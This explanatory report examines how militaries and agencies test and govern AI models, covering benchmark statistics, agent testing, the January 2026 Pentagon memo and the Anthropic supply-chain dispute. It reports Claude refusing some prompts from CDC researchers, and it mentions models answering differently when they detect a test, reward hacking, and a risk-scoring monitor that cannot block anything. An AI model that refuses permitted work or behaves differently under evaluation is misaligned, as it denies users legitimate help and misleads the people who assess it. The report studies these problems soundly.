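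One sample question concerns an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option permits the attack only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. One wrong option bans every attack that would kill a civilian, and the other allows such attacks without restriction. Many people with no legal training could reject both. The question doesn't test the difficult judgment a commander would face, which is whether 15 deaths are excessive in this case.

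Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers could use the benchmark to screen models. Like other benchmarks, it would be more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model is ready to act autonomously.

### How much a clean test proves

Fourteen of the 20 models in the table refused none of the 519 questions, but the test is too small to show that they never refuse a lawful question.

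Suppose a model refuses a proportion *p* of such questions. The chance that it answers *n* of them without refusing any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on the refusal rate at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, because at any higher rate a run with no refusals would be even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3/*n*. For 519 questions, this is 0.58 per cent, or one refusal in 173 questions.

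The same calculation applies to the army depot that summarises maintenance logs. If the model produced 519 summaries without dropping a fault, the depot could claim only that the failure rate was probably below 0.58 per cent. At 10,400 summaries a year, that limit would allow about 60 dropped faults. The depot's actual model drops a fault in 1 of every 500 summaries, so it would pass this test about 35 per cent of the time.

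To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, the depot would need about 3,000 summaries with no failures, or 15 weeks of output. If one summary contained a failure, the depot would need about 4,750 in total. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million would take three million trials with no failures.

These figures are also the best case, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Benchmark questions seldom meet either condition. Several questions may test the same rule, and a model that misapplies the rule is likely to get them all wrong. If the 519 questions covered only 100 separate rules, the test might provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials, which would raise the bound to 3 per cent.

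ARMOR's questions are also not a random sample of what officers ask. They are written in clean English from clauses in manuals, with the right answer among the options, while an officer might type half a sentence, leave out an important fact or paste in a report that contains an error. A model that can tell it is being tested may also answer differently than it would in use. The formula also doesn't protect against an enemy, who could find the one input in a million that makes a model fail and use it every time.

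Updates create a further problem because the bound applies only to the tested model. If the depot replaces that model, the 3,000 clean summaries are evidence about a model it no longer uses. Some of the evidence may still apply if the change is small, but somebody has to show that it is. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to field new models within 30 days of their release. The depot produces about 860 summaries in 30 days. If it got a new model every month and relied only on its own output, it could never show that the failure rate was below about 0.35 per cent.

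The depot could test faster by keeping several thousand old logs, with their faults already marked, and running each new model on all of them. This would take little effort because a simple program can check for the fault codes. The logs would gradually become less representative as the vehicles aged, so the depot would need to keep adding new logs.

### When the system under test is an agent

AI agents make it harder to say what a test covered. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considers whether existing methods could support such a promise, drawing on a review of 240 documented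 test practices and interviews with experts.

They divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two. For the depot, the claim might be that the model drops fewer than one fault in 1,000, and the evidence would be the 3,000 clean summaries. The argument would have to include reasons to expect next month's logs to resemble those in the test. Richard and colleagues think agents weaken this last part most. A programme could therefore adopt the procedure, complete every required test, and still have little basis for a decision because it would not know how the system will behave in the field.

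They identify eight assumptions behind established testing methods, and agents weaken all eight. Testers assume they can set limits on a system's possible behaviour, describe its inputs in advance and know what it will connect to, but an agent may choose its own sources and tools while it works. Testers also assume that a system behaves repeatably, that evidence about it stays current and that its objective doesn't change. But an agent that remembers earlier work changes slightly from week to week, even if nobody has updated it. The last two assumptions are that tests of the parts show how the whole system will behave, and that a person can supervise it.

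The number of steps in a task also matters. Suppose tests show only that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 0.58 per cent of steps. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, up to 11 per cent of tasks could fail. This figure assumes that the steps are independent, but in practice each step uses the results of earlier ones.

Richard and colleagues think developers and testers could still support narrower claims, such as one about an agent that operates within a defined mission and software-enforced limits. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring in use, and approvals should expire unless renewed. That is sensible advice for any model that changes often. But the paper relies on documents and interviews rather than trials of a fielded agent, so it shows where current methods are likely to fail, not how often they do. It also leaves human supervision, the safeguard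 the Pentagon most often promises, for later research.

### British and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. It differs from the American documents mainly because it is a directive that the ministry's own organisations must follow. Each major organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety. The rules implement five principles from 2022, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

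British project teams therefore have a clearer idea of who must answer for an AI system, while American testers have more published advice on how to find its faults. The two approaches would work well together, because a responsible officer who doesn't understand distribution shift may approve a tank detector trained without any images of snow, and a tester who recognizes the problem may have no power to stop its deployment. The ministry describes testing as a way to understand and improve systems as well as to assure their safety, in a definition that Richard and colleagues take from a 2026 publication. The CDAO gave its own testers similar advice.

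NATO's guidance is more general. Its 2021 AI strategy contains six principles, including reliability, traceability and governability (the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off). A revised strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide AI testing network that would use national test centres. Member states still buy and approve most of their own equipment, so the principles affect a system only if a national authority turns them into tests. Sharing tests also has limits. ARMOR's questions, for example, all come from American sources, so a model could answer them correctly and still give bad advice to an officer whose country has stricter rules of engagement.

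### What still applies in late 2026

The CDAO frameworks, the toolkit and the guidebook are guidance, so a programme manager who ignores them breaks no rule. Test teams can still use all of them in October 2026, though Task Force Lima closed in December 2024 and some of the policies behind the guidebook have also changed. The White House replaced one of these, a March 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, two months after the guidebook appeared. In January 2026 the Pentagon redefined Responsible AI, from which the guidebook takes many of its goals. The technical advice on drift and adversarial testing is as good as before, but testers can no longer rely on the earlier definition to justify the time and money for that work.

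Two binding American rules appear to remain in force. A 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and to check that testing was adequate. A 2024 instruction requires the Department of Defense to validate models and their data for "a specific intended use", and the department applies this to AI models in its guidebook. Testers could meet that requirement for the tank detector, but less easily for a chatbot on GenAI.mil, because the chatbot has no single intended use. JSP 936 and NATO's 2024 strategy also appear to be current. Of the two, only JSP 936 gives a named officer a duty to act.

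## How contracts and usage policies set the terms of military use

A contract can bind a deployer to a safety concept even if no one there has read the research behind it. Suppose the army depot buys its log summariser from an outside supplier. The developer's *usage policy*, its contractual rules on permitted uses of the model, might let mechanics read the summaries but forbid them to pass a vehicle as roadworthy on a summary alone. A test clause could require the supplier to show how often the model omits faults when it summarises several thousand old logs. An update clause could keep the current model in service until its replacement passes the same test.

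Developers are often badly placed to enforce contract clauses that limit military use. Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for national security work. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) found that the usage policy for this work is a purely contractual limit. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks the model, and it can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

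The department has more control over testing and updates. A new Claude model replaces the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it before they approve it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic's part is limited to responding to the department's feedback and requests. Policy determines how much time is allowed for these tests, and that policy changed in January 2026.

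### The memo of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo from Pete Hegseth to its senior leaders. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and started seven "pace-setting projects" to build it. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge (new tactics with and against AI), Agent Network (AI agents for battle management) and Ender's Foundry (simulation). Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents serve the department's offices. Each project has a single accountable leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to show users a first version.

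The rest of the memo consists mainly of orders:

| Order | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Field the latest AI models | CDAO | 30 days after public release |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | CDAO | 90 days (9 April) |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | Under secretary for acquisition | 180 days (8 July) |
| Create a "Barrier Removal Board" | Under secretary for research and engineering | None; meets monthly |
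| Bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo | CDAO | None |
| Deliver catalogues of data | Military departments and components | 30 days |
| Justify any refusal to give the CDAO data | The refusing office | 7 days |
| Choose three more projects to follow the first seven | Services, commands and agencies | 30 days |
| Appoint an AI integration lead | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | 30 days |
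| Submit plans for hiring AI staff | Each component | 60 days |

Hegseth also orders programme managers to buy systems whose parts another supplier can replace. This would help the depot change models, and it makes a supplier easier to drop.

In the sentence that matters most to safety researchers, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but in a document about AI models, "imperfect alignment" more naturally means models that don't fully do what people intend. He could instead mean that offices should go ahead before they have all agreed, since he twice uses the verb "align" elsewhere in the memo for policies that agree with each other, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates. But he deals with slow offices separately, under the heading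 of "blockers", and "imperfect alignment" would be an odd name for a disagreement between departments.

On that reading, Hegseth is accepting a risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official does this for a particular hazard after engineers have rated its severity and probability, whereas Hegseth does it in advance for a whole class of hazards that nobody has rated. His comparison is legitimate, since an army that gets useful tools late may lose people as a result. But the answer depends on the use, and the memo doesn't distinguish between a misaligned model that drafts white papers, which wastes an officer's time, and one that recommends targets, which could kill civilians.

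The order on "objectivity" also concerns alignment, though it doesn't use the word. Hegseth bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, which is an objection to how training shapes a model's behaviour. He names only two primary criteria for buying models, objectivity and quick delivery of new ones. A model that leaves out brake faults could meet both. He also orders the CDAO to measure use and "mission impact" and to base funding mainly on the results, but high usage figures don't reveal errors.

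The department must eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, security authorisations, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that testing rules are among the policies that inhibit, although removing blockers in testing could also mean fixing whatever holds testers up, such as a shortage of test data. The Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. On its face, that includes the two binding rules that testers still rely on, the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and the 2024 instruction on validating models, because both are department policy.

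Some of the orders soon had visible results. The department announced Agent Network before the six months were up. Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil within the 30-day target depends on whether its preview counts as a public release. The order on contract language had the greatest consequences, because one developer refused to accept it.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

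In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from early December. The January memo therefore turned a demand the department was already making of one supplier into a rule for every AI contract.

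Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, which the California court accepted, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

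The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he made the formal designation under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

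More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A dispute over the contract terms for Anthropic's model led these companies to reconsider or replace it, although nobody had shown that it did their work badly.

### Who decides what a model is ready for

Judge Rita Lin opened her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* with the two sides' positions. Anthropic says Claude isn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department says that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

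The department's argument rests on democratic accountability. Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace the government that commands them, but Anthropic is unelected. The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief supporting the government that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. A commander who has planned around a tool can't stop mid-operation to discuss its terms. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. That would have given the company a say in particular operations, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic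 had sought any role beyond the usage policy.

According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Restrictions on those uses would still have required somebody to decide whether a particular programme counted as mass surveillance, and the department could reasonably object to a supplier having a say in that decision.

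Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic based its proposed limits on "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he also raised reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and he argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

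These arguments partly address different questions, because a use can be lawful even if the model is unfit for it. It may be lawful, for example, for the depot to rely on a summariser that drops brake faults. So the department's principle leaves Anthropic's claim about weapons unanswered. But if unreliability is the only problem, a test clause would suit it better than a ban. The contract could permit the use once Claude had stayed below an agreed failure rate in realistic trials. Both sides would have to trust those trials. The January memo makes that harder because it allows 30 days to field a new model, and ruling out a rare failure takes thousands of trials.

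A test clause wouldn't have resolved the dispute over surveillance, because Anthropic's legal and moral objections would have remained even if its model had scored perfectly. Amodei had written publicly of "bright red lines", and the company said that dropping its limits would contradict its values. In February, Anthropic could have declined the sale, and the government could have bought from another supplier. The litigation arose because the government went further and tried to stop other agencies and contractors from using Anthropic's products.

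### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designation rested on two laws. The California court suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of vital AI technology during a war.

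On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the statute at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during operations. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, continued to negotiate with it after the designation, and later discussed working with it on Mythos, its new model. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had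 denied it a proper hearing beforehand.

In his memo, Michael also used the testing term "drift" in a confusing way, warning that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". Testers use the word for a growing mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The California court took Michael to mean data introduced by Anthropic, but a deployed Claude model doesn't change. Claude and every rival model can drift in the testers' sense, so drift is a poor reason to single out one supplier, though a good reason to keep testing. The government didn't explain in its record why the department's own tests would fail to find drift or hidden biases.

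The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that Congress had sabotage and malicious code in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas replied for the majority that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this is manipulation under the statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but the majority applied the definition to what Anthropic does, regardless of its reasons.

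The majority had some evidence of refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Both incidents look weaker as evidence in the California court's account. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Still, a commander may worry that a model will refuse an urgent request even without proof of bad faith. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA,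 like section 3252, required malicious intent.

The majority's reading makes alignment training a possible supply chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the reasoning holds even if the developer can't access the model after delivery. All major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the department could apply the same reasoning to any model on GenAI.mil. It would be unlikely to object to a refusal it wanted, such as ignoring an order hidden in a captured document. But a developer seeking defence work now has a reason to remove any refusal that an official might dislike, including one based on evidence that the model does the task badly.

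The D.C. majority said the two rulings on the statutes were compatible, but the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. majority found that the government acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

As of late November 2026, the department could still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. It had given itself until 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. The California injunction still blocked the section 3252 designation and related orders to other agencies. According to Mondaq, contractors had to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer told them to in writing. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advised them to treat the exclusion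 as an active requirement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

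The two sides still describe the contract differently. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). RedState, which is critical of Anthropic, lists weapons development among the uses the company had permitted. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial policy.

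### The terms rivals accepted

The department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models on GenAI.mil. Google's and OpenAI's models are both on that platform, so both companies have probably accepted that wording or something close to it. Google's arrangement predates the January memo by a month, but Hegseth's order covers any department contract for AI services.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his verdict isn't independent. A safety layer could be stricter than a usage policy, which relies on the customer to obey, because software can block a forbidden request. Its strength depends on who runs it, whether the department can switch it off and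 whether it works on classified networks. A safeguard may also do very little, as with Claude Gov's monitor, which can't block anything.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a layer that blocked lawful requests would put OpenAI in much the same position as Anthropic. Either the department would have to tolerate in OpenAI what it called a security risk in Anthropic, or the layer would have to let every lawful request through.

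### Lessons that agencies did not collect

Most AI contracts attract no lawsuits, and their clauses depend on what the officials who write them have learned from earlier contracts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined this in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). The report reviews 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across government. All the contracts predate the "any lawful use" order.

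None of the four agencies' policies required officials to collect lessons learned from buying AI. Officials at all four said they therefore weren't prepared to share such lessons through an online repository, as the White House had told agencies to do in its April 2025 guidance. GAO concludes that agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing requirements.

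Suppose the depot's contract gives the supplier ownership of the marked logs that the depot used for testing. When the depot wants to try a rival's model, it has to pay mechanics to mark several thousand logs again. It learns to insist on owning its test data and to require a new test whenever the model changes. If nobody records these lessons, a naval repair yard that buys a similar system the following year may accept the same bad terms. GAO didn't estimate how often this happens or what it costs.

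Some ways of buying AI make the missing clauses matter more. Agencies told GAO that they acquire AI as a service, in which the supplier provides outputs on an ongoing basis. Without an update clause, an agency may not know which model produced those outputs. Some companies offered AI to agencies that had no specific requirements for it, which leaves testers with no specification to check the system against. Agencies also used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations, often to develop more advanced systems. Officials drafting these agreements would have fewer standard clauses to copy.

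GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed. Defense Department contracting officers must now include "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. The January memo has no similar requirement for a test clause, so the depot would get one only if someone there knew to ask.

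## Staff, authority and incentives inside deploying organisations

Someone at the army depot who knows to ask for a test clause may still not get one. The contracting officer has to agree, the supplier may charge more, and mechanics have to spend weeks marking old logs. The depot's commander may prefer to skip all this if headquarters judges depots by how many trucks are ready to drive.

To turn a safety concept into a procedure, an organisation needs someone who understands the concept, someone with the authority to require the procedure, time to carry it out, and a reason for the people involved to care. An organisation may have only some of these. A bank may employ excellent machine learning specialists whom nobody has to listen to, or have a powerful risk committee whose members have never heard of prompt injection. The Pentagon is an unusually well-documented case because GAO spent two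 years examining it.

### Ten answers to a GAO survey

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out Responsible AI, its name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. A May 2021 memo set out six tenets, on topics such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The department's 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office.

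GAO surveyed ten components of the department. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes GAO's report at length, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition. Nine had established oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. These findings are mostly about documents, so some of the oversight bodies may not have met.

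News outlets disagree about what four of the ten respondents said about requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says they reported that the requirements for their projects weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", in GAO's words. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says they reported that no requirements matched the tenets. GAO's phrase fits either account. A project might have a requirement that conflicts with a tenet or, as seems more likely, it might have none on the subject. A missing requirement matters because testers check a system against its requirements, so they have no grounds for failing a target detector that doesn't report its own uncertainty if nobody required it to.

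When GAO asked whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, seven respondents said yes and three answered "don't know". Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so the three may not have decided yet. But monitoring is hard to add later. At an Air Force workshop in June 2022, Chad Bieber, a CDAO tester, warned that engineers can't add measuring instruments to an AI component after the fact, because that might change how the software operates.

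Six respondents told GAO that their offices had "identified risk(s)" in using the system "in an operational environment", and four said theirs had not. A safety engineer would probably worry more about the four, since the purpose of a risk review is to find risks.

GAO warns that its ten cases can't show how common any of this is. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them, and CDAO officials thought the true number of uses was probably higher. The respondents answered between June and August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and Hegseth told them in his January memo to move faster.

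### Three people in ten posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the components put the tenets into practice. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. If those three people divided the 378 reported uses equally, each would cover 126 and have about two working days a year for each use. This overstates the division's load, because the components do most of the daily work, but it suggests how little individual advice the division could give.

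The Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group where officials from across the department discuss such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. While the division wrote this advice, the components could not use the council to ask how to apply it.

Officials from four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration might have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to find out what other components did. A Marine Corps respondent also told GAO that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, so staff working on those systems could know the right procedure but be unable to carry it out.

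The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter to set out its members' duties or how often it must meet. Military Times quotes GAO's conclusion that the council "is at risk of lapsing again". GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both, but CDAO officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

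In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, about four years after the department planned them. That count gives equal weight to tasks of very different difficulty. Naming or hiring Responsible AI leads, one of the first tasks the components completed, takes much less work than getting tools onto a classified network.

The department doesn't know how many AI specialists it has, so it is hard to tell whether expertise elsewhere makes up for the seven vacancies. FEDweek reported that, in an earlier review, GAO found the department could not say which positions need AI skills or who counts as an AI worker. The department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. Civilian agencies have similar difficulties. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals,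 told GAO that it struggled to hire and develop AI staff and to comply with federal AI policy.

The Pentagon's operational test office has also shrunk. It oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports the results to Congress, and in 2022 it was working with the CDAO on guidance for testing AI. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The order left the armed services' own test organisations in place, so some testing continues. But those organisations belong to the services whose equipment they test, and the central office existed partly to check on them.

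### Who can insist on a test

The six tenets are less binding than they sound. Czyz told NPR that they come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction". The CDAO writes guidance, and the components carry it out with staff they find themselves. A CDAO official who thinks a target detector needs more testing can advise the Army, but the 2021 memo alone doesn't give that official the power to stop the Army from fielding it.

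The CDAO's reporting line has also changed. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth later put in charge of the board that waives requirements to speed up fielding. The same official now oversees AI and removes obstacles to it. This could work well, since someone who answers for both delays and failures has reason to weigh one against the other, but it will work badly if the secretary measures only delays. Hegseth's memo calls for monthly progress reports on his chosen projects, but not for monthly reports on errors.

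The Responsible AI Division has a similar double task. CDAO officials told GAO that it is meant to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while also reducing regulatory barriers. Under the January strategy, Responsible AI also means using models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Responsible AI officials may therefore have to object to a developer's safety restrictions.

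Members of both parties have complained about unclear responsibility. In May 2025 Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said the department had plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". In September 2026 three Democratic senators wrote that agencies seemed to have put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. People who test equipment had raised the same problem years earlier at the workshop Bieber attended. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) records the views of individual speakers there. Jacob Martinez, from an Air Force software-testing squadron, said the end user ultimately assumes the risk. The next day, participants discussed the lack of clear ownership of liability and requirements.

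If the end user at the depot is a mechanic, Martinez's answer assigns the risk to the person least able to change the system. The older military standard, MIL-STD-882E, handles this better because it requires a designated official to accept the risk.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), all of the ministry's organisations have nominated the senior officers that JSP 936 calls for, and each officer must ensure there are suitable processes and a way to escalate concerns. Whether an escalated concern stops anything depends on the person who receives it.

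### Two or three years for a new idea

Martinez also said he had usually seen the department take two to three years to accept, fund and explore a new technical concept. If the depot received a new model every month, as the January memo might allow, it would go through 24 to 36 models in that time.

This is one official's account from before ChatGPT was released. Some concepts have reached government faster. Prompt injection appeared in a US government publication in under two years, although being published is an earlier stage than being funded. Comparing the delay with model releases also makes it look worse than it is for concepts. A tester who learned about reward hacking in 2023 can still use that knowledge after a new Gemini release. Test methods go out of date much sooner. A set of disguised prompts that hides a test from one model may not work on its successor, and may be useless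 by the time a programme has secured funding for it.

Part of the delay comes from how the department pays for testing. Martinez's squadron mostly charges other offices for its services. Marshall Kendrick, who worked on testing for air operations centres, explained that an organisation funded this way needs a contract before it can hire people and build tools. Dave Coppler, from another test squadron, said his unit did not want to put AI behaviour into its simulated aircraft until the real F-15Es, F-22s and F-35s began to use AI. Waiting was a reasonable way to spend a limited budget, but testers then start learning only when the system arrives. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that this is late, because an organisation needs some prior knowledge to recognise what it should learn.

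Pay makes it harder to catch up. Martinez said that industry offered experts more than he could, so he proposed recruiting graduates as interns and keeping them for two or three years. They would bring the latest techniques from university and receive training in return. But he also estimated that a new idea would take about that long to start being explored, so the graduates might leave just as work began on the ideas they had brought.

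When GAO reviewed AI purchases at four agencies, officials at all four said they "had to figure out how to acquire AI on their own", according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*. Officials who have to work this out themselves have less time to think about how to test the models they buy.

### Who owns the risk in a company

Companies rarely let auditors publish their vacancies, so the evidence about unfilled posts comes mainly from surveys and interviews. IBM's *防衛分野における「責任あるAI」原則の実装*, a Japanese page about responsible AI in defence, cites a survey by IBM's research arm in which 79 per cent of executives called AI ethics important to their overall AI strategy, but fewer than 25 per cent had put common principles into practice. IBM sells help with AI governance, so it benefits if companies appear to need it. Still, the gap is large, and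 companies seem to have adopted the wording of AI ethics without changing their procedures.

McKinsey's *The state of AI*, published in March 2025, reported that 28 per cent of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 per cent said the board was. A chief executive can stop a release but won't read the test results for every chatbot, so the decision usually depends on whether someone more junior thinks a problem is worth reporting.

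The home insurer's chatbot shows why staff might keep quiet about poor test results. It was wrong about cover in 3 per cent of its answers, compared with 1 per cent for the insurer's own staff. On 40,000 questions a year, that is 800 more misled customers, or 200 in three months. Suppose each of them costs the claims department £150 in complaints and compensation, and the team could fix the chatbot in three months. Launching now instead of waiting would cost the claims department £30,000 and save the call centre £20,000 in wages. The insurer as a whole would lose £10,000, but the product manager, whose bonus depends on launching this quarter, would still be better off. The manager would have this incentive even if everyone involved was careful and understood the test results.

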